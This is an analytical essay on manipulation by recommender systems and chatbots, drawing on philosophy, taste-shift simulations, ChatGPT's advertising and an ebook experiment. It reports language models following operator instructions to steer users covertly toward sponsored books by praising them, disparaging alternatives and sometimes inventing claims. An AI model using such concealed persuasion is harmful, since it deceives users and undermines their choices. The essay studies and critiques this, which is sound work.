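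If manipulation requires intention, a recommender system seems unable to manipulate anyone, because it doesn't want anything, and the company's staff may not know what it has learned to do. For example, a system might learn that people who have just ordered funeral flowers rarely refuse expensive delivery, and start to offer it to them first, even though no employee planned this.

Nys and Engelen answer that software can be a tool of manipulation without being a manipulator, just as a billboard has no intentions but the advertiser who designed it does. Their answer is convincing when staff choose the tactic themselves, but less so for the flower shop, where staff set only a goal of higher sales.

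The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several other answers. One is to drop the requirement of intention, and another is to say software manipulates only in a looser sense. A third is to blame designers who took too little care to keep the system from using manipulative methods. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through a mixture of intent and recklessness, by aiming to get their way and not caring enough how. That describes the flower shop's staff if they never checked how the system raised sales. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly looks for manipulation among influences that are not accidental, even if nobody intended them, and mentions recommender systems.

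Staff also cannot plead ignorance once they see that grieving customers are buying expensive delivery. If they then leave the system as it is, they have chosen to keep using it. StubHub's managers were in this position after their experiment, because they knew how showing fees late in the purchase affected spending.

### Whether influence has to go unnoticed

One objection to the second premise is that most people know shops want to sell them things. Many sites also label their ads and publish general explanations of their rankings. But a guest may know that a hotel site earns commission without knowing that it moved a particular hotel from tenth place to first. Susser and colleagues argue that people need to know who is influencing them, how and why, and that even a clear notice isn't enough to neutralise manipulation.

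Other influences work even when people understand them fully. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of alcohol. She relapses and loses the promotion, and his openness about the plan does not make it acceptable.

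In a milder commercial example, StubHub showed buyers the full price, including fees, before they paid but after they had picked their seats. The critic could therefore revise the second premise to cover influences that users either don't notice or can't easily resist. The revised premise wouldn't cover a label that guests understand and can act on, as in case A.

### Whether recommendations exploit weaknesses

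Predictions about a customer can concern their interests and values as well as their weaknesses. In one of Nys and Engelen's examples, a woman enjoys running, values her health and needs new shoes. A shop that knows this can show her a suitable pair. They say the shop has exploited her autonomy without violating it, since she is doing what she wants. Many personalised recommendations are probably like this. Nys and Engelen add that clever marketing may change which vegetarian product people buy, but it won't sell meat to committed vegetarians.

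The critic can reply that a system trained on sales can't distinguish the runner from a gambler who is trying to stop, and will recommend products to both. Nys and Engelen use gambling sites as an example of designs that make unwanted urges harder to resist. They think a company does wrong if it can foresee that its design will undermine some users' autonomy, even if it only meant to make money.

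In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target ads. The report is evidence that a platform may be able to detect when people are vulnerable, but it isn't enough to establish the third premise. To show that a particular shop exploits weaknesses, a researcher would need to find that its recommendations change when customers are tired or upset, and that customers then make choices that are worse by their own standards.

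### Whether ordinary shops manipulate too

Critics of the fourth premise point out that supermarkets put profitable brands at eye level and that few shoppers think about why. Some product has to go there, just as some hotel has to come first in a list. If influence is unavoidable, it may seem unfair to blame anyone for using it.

Even when some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, a particular influence may be avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. He could have avoided that bump. Similarly, a site has to put some hotel first but doesn't have to choose the one that pays the most.

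The answer shows that shops are responsible for how they arrange things, but not that every profitable arrangement is manipulative. One reply open to the critic is to accept that supermarkets manipulate their customers a little. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come in degrees, and suggest that targeted online advertising makes an old problem worse. Unlike a supermarket shelf, which is the same for every customer, a targeted advert can be tailored to one person and shown when they are tired.

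Another way to judge whether a recommendation is manipulative is to look at what the customer has asked for. Patricia Greenspan has argued that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and a shop's terms with its customers differ from an adviser's. Few people think a supermarket puts a brand of cereal at eye level because it suits them best, but a list headed "recommended for you" invites them to believe that its items were chosen for that reason. This could explain why a hotel site that hides its commissions seems worse than a supermarket that sells its best shelves to the highest bidder. It also means that a site could avoid the charge of manipulation by making clear that its list is a commercial display rather than personal advice.

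### Whether manipulation undermines autonomy

Susser and colleagues defend the fifth premise by arguing that manipulation can lead people to pursue goals they haven't chosen, such as owning something they never wanted, and to act for reasons that aren't truly their own. They think this is harmful even if the manipulator wants to help. For example, someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly vanished would be pleased, but might also be confused about why they had changed.

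In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people free themselves from social expectations. One user, Cordula, reflects on her goals, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all of it and responds well to reasons, yet the app seems to have taken over her life. Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers must test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy, rather than assume that it does.

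The example is not fully convincing. If Cordula understands what the app does and can weigh its advice, it is unclear why this counts as manipulation, and if she can't resist it, she may no longer be autonomous. The runner who needs shoes may be a better example, because a shop might push its own brand on her without caring about her reasons, and she would still be doing something she values.

Sarah Buss, another philosopher, objects more generally that manipulators usually need their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She adds that people may reasonably accept some manipulation, since it is common in courtship. Defenders of the premise can reply that a guest who chooses a hotel on false information is less able to get what they want, even though they made the choice themselves. This reply fits case B well, but it is weaker when applied to a shop whose customers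 understand what they are buying.

The critic could instead give up the claim that manipulation always reduces autonomy and explain differently why manipulation is wrong. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator uses the target's capacity to reason as a means to the manipulator's ends. A hotel site that hides its commissions relies on guests to reason sensibly from its ranking, because a guest who ignored the ranking would not book the promoted hotel.

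Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct wrong. On her view, manipulating someone is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The hotel site would then be wrong to mislead its guests, and the shop in case C might be wrong to misuse its customers' data. A critic could make either complaint without first defining manipulation.

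## Whether recommendations change what people want

Suppose a hotel site lists an expensive spa hotel first and shows a high predicted rating for it. The listing may change a guest's choice, if they book the hotel because they saw it first. It may change how much they value the hotel, if the rating makes them willing to pay more for the same room. Or it may change their tastes, if they come to want a spa on every trip, even when they book through a site that doesn't promote spas.

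A lasting change of taste would give a firm the most influence, because it would also affect what people buy elsewhere and months later. But it is the hardest effect to detect. For example, a guest who now books a spa every year may only have discovered something they would always have liked.

### Choosing a different option

A recommendation can change a choice by bringing an option to someone's attention or by suggesting that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the system's 750 highest-ranked films into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Some films from the second group appeared only in surveys that asked users how good they expected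 each film to be, which drew attention to a film without recommending it. Films in the third group, the control, were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

Over six months, users watched 1.2 percent of the control films, about 1.4 percent of those in the survey-only group and about 3 percent of those the site could recommend. Most of the effect therefore came from the recommendation itself and little from drawing attention to the film. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to open the film's information page. MovieLens gains nothing from steering its users, so trusting it is reasonable, but people may trust a site that earns commission just as much.

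*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes similar evidence from an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which showed 95 percent of customers its usual recommendations and 5 percent a selection based on popularity. The usual recommendations led people to search and click more and made them more likely to buy.

Other people's opinions can reverse a choice. In *To Switch or Not To Switch*, Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011) asked participants to choose between pairs of items, then to choose again after learning what others preferred. Participants reversed 14.1 percent of their choices if they chose again immediately and 22.4 percent if they waited, though some of the later reversals may simply have been second thoughts. They were most likely to switch when a moderate number of people disagreed with them.

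People may follow a recommendation even if it isn't based on their preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites research in which users closely followed random recommendations. If so, the fact that people often follow a system's recommendations doesn't necessarily mean that the system predicts their preferences well.

### Valuing the same option differently

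Many recommenders have shown users a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, for things they haven't tried. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether such predictions affect the ratings people then give. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Most also saw a randomly assigned "prediction" of either 1.5 or 4.5. The table shows the participants' average ratings.

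| When and how people saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before, from a system described as being at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. Psychologists call this pull toward a displayed number "anchoring". The effect was not statistically significant when the researchers told participants the system was still under development, so people weren't just copying any number they saw.

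Whether people saw the prediction before or after the episode made no significant difference. A prediction shown afterwards can't have changed how much someone laughed at the episode, so it presumably changed how they judged or reported the experience. This makes the result weaker evidence that recommendations alter enjoyment.

In a second experiment, 197 participants each watched a show that a working recommender had picked for them. The researchers raised some of the displayed predictions by 1.5 points and lowered others by the same amount. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the system's true prediction, while those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from a prediction moved their ratings by about 0.35 points in the same direction. The journal version,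 *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, reaches the same conclusions.

Part of the effect may come from how the question is asked. Someone who has just seen a star rating and must answer in stars can repeat that rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, find that this match between scales contributes to the bias but isn't its only cause.

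The team's experiments with money support that conclusion, because participants named prices instead of giving star ratings. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports that randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for digital songs, even when they had to listen to a sample first. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star raised the amount by 10 to 15 percent. A shop could therefore profit from inflating its predicted ratings even if customers can try the product before buying. But participants named their prices soon after seeing the recommendations, so the effect may not have lasted.

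Anchored ratings can also contaminate a recommender's data and make its later recommendations worse, as *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes. Suppose a user would have given a film 3 stars, but gives it 3.5 after seeing the site predict 4.5. The system then records a stronger liking for the film, even though the user's tastes may not have changed.

### How changing tastes could pay

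A recommendation system can have an incentive to change people's tastes even if nobody designed it to do so. Suppose a bookshop recommends one book a month to each of 100 readers who like literary novels. If it recommends a literary novel, 50 of them buy it. If it recommends a thriller in the first month, only 40 do, but those 40 come to like thrillers, which are easier to match to readers, and 36 of them buy another in the second month. The other 60 are recommended a literary novel that month, and 30 buy it. The shop sells 106 books over the two months, compared with 100 if it had recommended only literary novels.

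| Recommended in month 1 | Sales in month 1 | Sales in month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary novel | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Thriller | 40 | 66 | 106 |

A system that maximises the next sale recommends the literary novel. If the system is instead rewarded for total purchases over both months, it can learn by trial and error to recommend the thriller first, even if its programmers never thought about anyone's taste in books.

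A shop can also gain from changing tastes because some products are more profitable. Suppose the new thriller fans buy no more often than other readers, so only 20 of the 40 buy in the second month. Total sales then fall to 90. But if the shop earns 2.4 on a thriller and 2 on a literary novel, starting with the thriller still raises its profit from 200 to 204.

The sales figures would be the same whether the recommendation gave the 40 buyers a taste for thrillers or only revealed one they already had. The system can work without distinguishing these cases, but anyone who wants to know whether it changed people's tastes has to distinguish them.

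*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied the incentive to change users' preferences, using simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect the system to serve well. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved users strongly toward one such taste. A recommender that optimised only for the next choice moved them in the same direction, but less. Banning long-term goals would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

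The researchers deliberately designed the simulation to reward a system for changing users' tastes. The results show that a system can find this strategy, but not how often commercial systems do.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to check a recommender before launch. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to estimate each user's current tastes and predict the next choice. They then use the model to predict how tastes would change under the new recommender. In tests with simulated users, the model's estimates were nearly as good as those of a benchmark given the true rules of taste change. Nobody knows those rules for real people, and the method also relies on an assumption about how a person's tastes translate into choices.

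*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that other researchers take a theory of how preferences change from existing work instead of learning it from data. That theory largely determines whether a change can last. For example, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that people drift back toward an innate opinion when they stop consuming what the platform recommends. Suppose a user's taste starts at 0 and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. If each new taste is 50 percent the innate taste, 30 percent the previous one and 20 percent the recommendation, a user who always clicks settles at about 0.29. If they then stop clicking, their taste falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two. In such a model, the platform has to keep influencing users to sustain the change, and users can protect themselves by clicking less whenever they notice they have drifted too far, though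 they give up some content they would have enjoyed.

### Looking for lasting change

One attempt to find such effects in real data uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced it in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* to estimate how much effort a user must make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed. Rystrøm (2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*.

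The calculation multiplies each star rating by how well the book fits a category, from 0 to 1, and adds up the results for each period. Three five-star thrillers that fit perfectly give a score of 15. A reader has changed preferences if their score goes from more than two standard deviations above their own recent average to more than two below it. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. A reader with scores of 9, 8 and 7 in between has a barrier of 24, while one with only the 9 has a barrier of 9.

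Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found roughly 50,000 users who had changed preferences in this sense. After adjusting for how many books people rated, the barrier grew by 1.8 percent a year, or about 43 percent over 20 years.

Rystrøm says this is not a "smoking gun". Amazon's recommendations probably depend mainly on browsing and purchases, which the data don't include. The users are also unusually active reviewers, and there are few observations from the early years. There is no comparison group without recommendations, so the rise could come from changes in Amazon's catalogue or in how people write reviews. The measure also exists only for people who changed category, so it misses anyone the system kept in the same category throughout.

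Rystrøm also describes an earlier study of MovieLens that found contrary evidence. The films that users encountered became slightly less diverse over time, but the decline was smaller among users who followed the recommendations.

The 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues on bedtime reminders is better evidence of a lasting effect, because the platform assigned users at random. For one week in spring 2022, the platform ranked the celebrities' reminder videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The analysis compared 100,000 users eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. About 18 percent of the eligible group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the other group. Eight weeks after the campaign, the eligible group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

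Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the system learned from users' responses to the boost, since it had rarely shown some of them celebrity videos before. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in recommendations was almost 4 percent higher for the eligible group than for the other group, and the share of book videos was 2.4 percent lower. The categories that gained tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw a lot of.

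Users also became more likely to watch what the system showed them. This increase was spread across almost all categories, whereas it should have been largest for related videos if the campaign had worked like an advert for celebrities. Luo and colleagues therefore think that the system got better at choosing videos, although they can't fully rule out that the campaign made people more attached to the platform. Showing both groups the same unpersonalised list afterwards would have been a clearer test, because a difference in their choices would have meant that the users had changed and not just their feeds.

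The evidence that commercial recommendations change lasting tastes is much weaker than the evidence that they change choices. Randomised experiments show directly that recommendations change choices. The evidence on lasting tastes consists of a trend in Amazon ratings with several possible causes, a simulation designed to make taste change profitable, and a field experiment whose results its authors attribute mainly to changes in the system. But people may acquire tastes over years, and an experiment lasting a few weeks could easily miss this.

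### Which tastes should count

Even clear proof that a shop changed someone's tastes wouldn't show that it harmed them. Suppose a customer is content with ordinary coffee, and a year of recommendations gives them a taste for a speciality brand. The table shows what each coffee is worth to them and what they gain after paying for it.

| | Ordinary coffee, price 5 | Speciality coffee, price 15 |
|---|---|---|
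| Earlier tastes | Worth 12, gain of 7 | Worth 13, loss of 2 |
| Later tastes | Worth 8, gain of 3 | Worth 20, gain of 5 |

The speciality coffee is the right choice for the customer's new tastes, but a waste of money by their earlier ones. Their gain has still fallen from 7 to 5, and a study that measured consumer surplus only after the change would miss this loss. The customer might object that they have learned to appreciate coffee and that their old enjoyment doesn't compare.

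The same difficulty applies to defining commercial steering, because a system that served only this customer's interests would recommend different coffees depending on which of the customer's tastes it used.

Judging recommendations by people's earlier tastes protects them from a seller who creates a need and then charges for meeting it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh adopt this standard when they treat any departure from a user's original opinion as a loss. But learning to love opera would then be a loss too. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

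It seems reasonable to respect the tastes people have after recommendations have changed them, because those tastes reflect what they want now. But then any successful change justifies itself. If a firm could make people adore its product, their adoration would count in favour of what the firm did.

Carroll and colleagues also consider how tastes would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, they would compare its users with people who could take in everything available and fully control how their preferences developed. Since no such people exist, they use the tastes that simulated users develop when recommendations are random. This is a poor substitute in a shop that stocks mainly its own brands, because even random recommendations would mostly show those brands.

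To avoid relying on one standard, they train a recommender to maximise

$$R = r_{\text{current}} + \nu_1 r_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 r_{\text{random}}$$

where each $r$ is the value of the user's choices according to one set of tastes. These are the tastes the user has at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the last two count. With equal weights for all three, the simulated results were:

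| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement was the best of the three by users' current tastes and the worst by both other standards. A firm that looked only at engagement would have chosen it. The added terms reduced engagement somewhat and greatly improved the other results. But the researchers chose the equal weights, and someone who thinks people are entitled to outgrow their old tastes would give users' initial tastes less weight.

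Another possible standard is what a person would prefer on reflection, if they knew how they had acquired a taste and who had profited from it. This is close to asking which of their desires they endorse. By this standard, the change can count as good for the coffee drinker, who is glad to have learned something, and bad for the gambler, who wishes they had never started. However, people reflect with the tastes they have at the time, so the coffee drinker might have refused the change beforehand and welcomed it afterwards, even if they thought carefully both times.

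Sellers can reduce the problem by asking customers before trying to change their tastes. People who sign up for a wine course know that they may end up with expensive tastes, and they chose the course before it could influence them. A coffee shop could ask customers whether they want to explore more expensive brands, and keep its recommendations within their usual price range if they say no.

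## Persuasion by conversational assistants

A ranked list influences customers mainly through its order, but a conversational assistant can also argue for a product. If someone asks for help buying coffee, the assistant can find out what they usually drink, recommend a more expensive brand and explain why that brand suits them, in the same tone it uses when helping them with a spreadsheet.

### How promotion enters a chat

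Suppose someone asks an assistant for running shoes that grip wet pavements, and a shoe brand will pay for their attention. The operator can sell it in three main ways:

- The assistant answers as usual, and a labelled advert for the brand appears below the answer.
- The assistant shows several shoes with neutral descriptions and puts the brand's shoe first.
- The operator instructs the model to favour the brand, and the model recommends its shoes in its own words.

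Users can skip a separate advert because they can see where the answer ends. A sponsored item in first place works much as it does on a hotel site. An instruction to the model is harder to spot, because the operator normally puts it in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts and users don't see. If a user asks about shoes, the instruction can affect which ones the model mentions, how warmly it describes them and how it replies when the user asks for something cheaper. The user can't compare the answer with one written without the instruction.

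### How ChatGPT selects and displays adverts

OpenAI shows adverts in ChatGPT that are separate from its answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the first test began in the United States on 9 February 2026, with adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no adverts, and people on the Free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. Each advert appears below the answer and shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image.

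A separate system chooses ChatGPT's adverts, so a fault in it doesn't delay the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how this system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find possible matches. A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The system takes into account what the user seems to want, the advert's text and the page it links to. Advertisers can also describe the conversations they hope to appear in, though this doesn't guarantee a place. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system may also use past chats.

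The remaining candidates compete in what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose one shoe advert has a relevance of 0.5 and bids $3 per click, while another has a relevance of 0.4 and bids $5. The first scores 1.5 and the second 2.0, so the less relevant advert wins because its seller bid more, and the seller pays $3.75 per click. When the test launched, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant advert first.

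OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and says it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also promises to label every advert, keep conversations private from advertisers, and let users dismiss adverts or switch off personalisation. It shows no adverts to users it believes are under 18, and in the original test it kept adverts away from topics such as health and politics.

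OpenAI's promise to keep adverts from influencing answers is its most important one for autonomy, because a biased answer is much harder to notice than an advert. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because people who couldn't detect bias would continue to trust them. A better test would compare the answers given to the same shopping questions on Free accounts with adverts and Free accounts that had opted out. Even that would miss any commercial influence introduced during training, which would affect both groups' answers equally.

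Adverts can steer a user's choice even when the assistant's answer is independent of them. Someone might read a good recommendation for shoes, click on the advert below it and buy a worse pair. Keeping adverts separate from the answer protects the advice, but the user still has to decide how much attention to give the advert.

The programme has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, about an eightieth of Amazon's advertising revenue, annualised from its latest quarter. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* (2026) gives figures of 83 countries and, for late August,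 20,000 advertisers. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though this figure includes subscribers and minors who see no adverts.

### Adverts that answer questions

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, 2026). A user who clicks on an advert can chat with an agent that the business sponsors and ask, for instance, how a product works or which version to buy. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the test involves some US advertisers. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat.

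A sponsored agent has a commercial purpose, and the promise of independent answers covers only ChatGPT itself. Users have some protection because they chose to click on an advert and know which business is behind it. But the agent is inside the same app and may write very much like ChatGPT. It would be useful to know how many users distinguish between the two.

OpenAI has since made its adverts more prominent and added more ways to buy them. In October, it announced a visual format that would appear while ChatGPT generates an image. By the end of that month, it had also introduced a wider standard advert and made multi-image adverts available to all advertisers (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*). In early November, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* (The Information, 2026) reported deals with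 two companies whose software lets advertisers set budgets and place bids. None of these changes puts promotion into ChatGPT's answers.

### An experiment with ebooks

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when an operator tells a model to promote products. They recruited 2,012 Americans who read ebooks. Each participant chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles that cost $7.40 on average. The software randomly designated one in five of the books they saw as sponsored.

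One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Whenever the model searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. The four chat groups differed in how the chatbot treated the sponsored book:

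- With chat placement, it showed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally.
- With persuasion, it followed an instruction to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- With labelled persuasion, it followed a similar instruction, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" beside them.
- With concealed persuasion, it followed an instruction to persuade people without letting them notice.

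| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. With search placement, the share was not significantly higher than that. Chat placement did not raise it significantly over search, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement. If this put nobody off the sponsored books, it diverted about 47 percent of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. The five models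 did not differ significantly.

Salvi and colleagues stress that the rate with chatbot persuasion was nearly three times the rate with search placement. That comparison makes the chatbot look more effective than it should, because the top places on their search page had hardly any effect, whereas Farronato and colleagues found that position clearly affected choices on Amazon. The comparison between the chat groups is more informative, since those participants used the same interface.

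The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Labels may still help, because with about 400 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a true reduction of around 12 points. Even that would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The team also ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

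### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50 percent, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

In the persuasion group, only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias, but about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. When the persuasion was concealed, 14.6 percent reported bias. Judging by their scores, roughly a tenth of people in the two placement groups also reported bias, and they mostly named the wrong books. Concealment therefore brought suspicion close to its background level.

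It also halved the effect, from about 41 points above chance to about 21. An operator that earns a lot from repeat customers might accept the smaller effect, because steering is more profitable when fewer people notice it.

A score of 35.1 percent seems low for people who could see the word "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have read every label and seen no bias in a promotion that the chatbot openly declared. The score therefore doesn't show how many people overlooked the labels.

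These results bear on the dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits concealed persuasion well but fits labelled persuasion less easily, even though labelled persuasion influenced more people. A regulator who adopted their definition could prohibit the less effective method and permit the more effective one.

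### The book or a dollar

The researchers then offered participants one dollar in place of their book. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, depending on the group, and the differences between groups were not significant. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as attached to their choice as people who had used a search page, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction.

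The test is too coarse to support a much stronger conclusion. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so they can't have valued it highly. Among those who kept their book, the test doesn't distinguish between one worth $1.50 to its reader and one worth $6, so persuasion could have led people to books they valued several dollars less without changing the result. Participants also decided before reading any of the book, when they knew little about it beyond what the chatbot had told them.

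Next, the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people decide again. In each of the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large in the labelled group, whose members already knew that the chatbot was promoting books. They may have learned more about how it did so, or they may have reacted to hearing the study described as research on manipulation.

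On Garnett's account of autonomy, it matters whether people would endorse an influence if they knew about it. The second decision comes close to measuring this but does not, because a person can resent how a chatbot sold them a novel and still want to read it.

### How the models persuaded

To see what the models did, the researchers listed eleven persuasive strategies and used three newer language models to look for them in the transcripts. They counted a strategy as present only if all three agreed, and the results closely matched human judgements. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often the models used the main strategies for sponsored books than for other books.

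| Strategy | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the user's stated tastes | +65 | +33 |
| Adding caveats or warnings | −55 | −38 |
| Giving a flat, minimal description | −42 | −8 |

In the ordinary persuasion group, the models also used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book. They often cited a book's popularity or made claims about its reception that might be true but had no support in the catalogue. Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so checking the transcripts for false statements would miss most of the persuasion. With labels, the models behaved much the same way but sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

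Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Praise was so common that its effect was hard to detect. The models chose their own tactics in response to each conversation, so these findings are correlations. A reader who was already keen on the sponsored book might have prompted the model to say less about the others. Still, downplaying the alternatives is a plausible way to mislead someone, because a customer may discount a salesperson's enthusiasm for one product but take a mild warning about another as a sign of honesty.

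### What random sponsorship shows about harm

The experiment gives unusually clean evidence that a model can steer choices, because the software chose the sponsored books at random. They were on average as good and as suitable as the other books it had found, so quality can't explain why so many people picked them. A system that served only the reader would have led about 20 percent of people to a sponsored book, so at least 41 percent of the persuasion group ended up with a different book than they would have with such a system.

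Sponsoring books at random is much less useful for measuring how badly people fared. Suppose five books are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to a reader, and one is sponsored at random. If a chatbot always talks the reader into the sponsored book, the reader gets 6 on average. That is a loss of 4 for someone who would have recognised the best book, but no loss for someone who can't tell the books apart and would have averaged 6 anyway. Real readers presumably fall somewhere in between, but the experiment can't show where because it didn't measure how much they enjoyed the books. The catalogue also came from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so even a poor match was a book that many people had liked, whereas a poorly matched insurance policy could do far more harm.

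Sponsorship outside the laboratory isn't random. Promotion would do less harm than it did in the experiment if the sellers with the most suitable products bid the most, as in Bergemann and Bonatti's model of targeted advertising. It would do more harm if the highest bids came from sellers with large margins and mediocre products. Salvi and colleagues add that a real advertiser could match products to people's tastes, which might persuade even more of them. The share of people persuaded could therefore rise while the harm to each of them fell.

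Harm to autonomy depends less on these calculations. A model that warns people against four books because a fifth is sponsored gives them skewed evidence, which counts against the model on the reasons account even if they love the sponsored book.

### Higher spending without a sponsor

In an article for the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe an experiment in which they gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Unlike the ebook readers, these participants gave up money of their own if they chose a more expensive item. One group searched in the usual way. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive items within the budget.

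People who used the assistants spent more than those who searched on their own, but their purchases did not have higher Amazon ratings. The difference in spending was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at more than one euro on average, or about 7 percent of the budget.

Zac and Gal conclude that the assistants raised prices without improving value. The ratings are limited evidence for this, since stars may not show whether a T-shirt fits well or survives the wash. A safer conclusion is that people paid more without getting products that other customers rated higher. The experiment could also have missed modest differences in quality, because each of the four groups had only about 66 people if they were equal in size.

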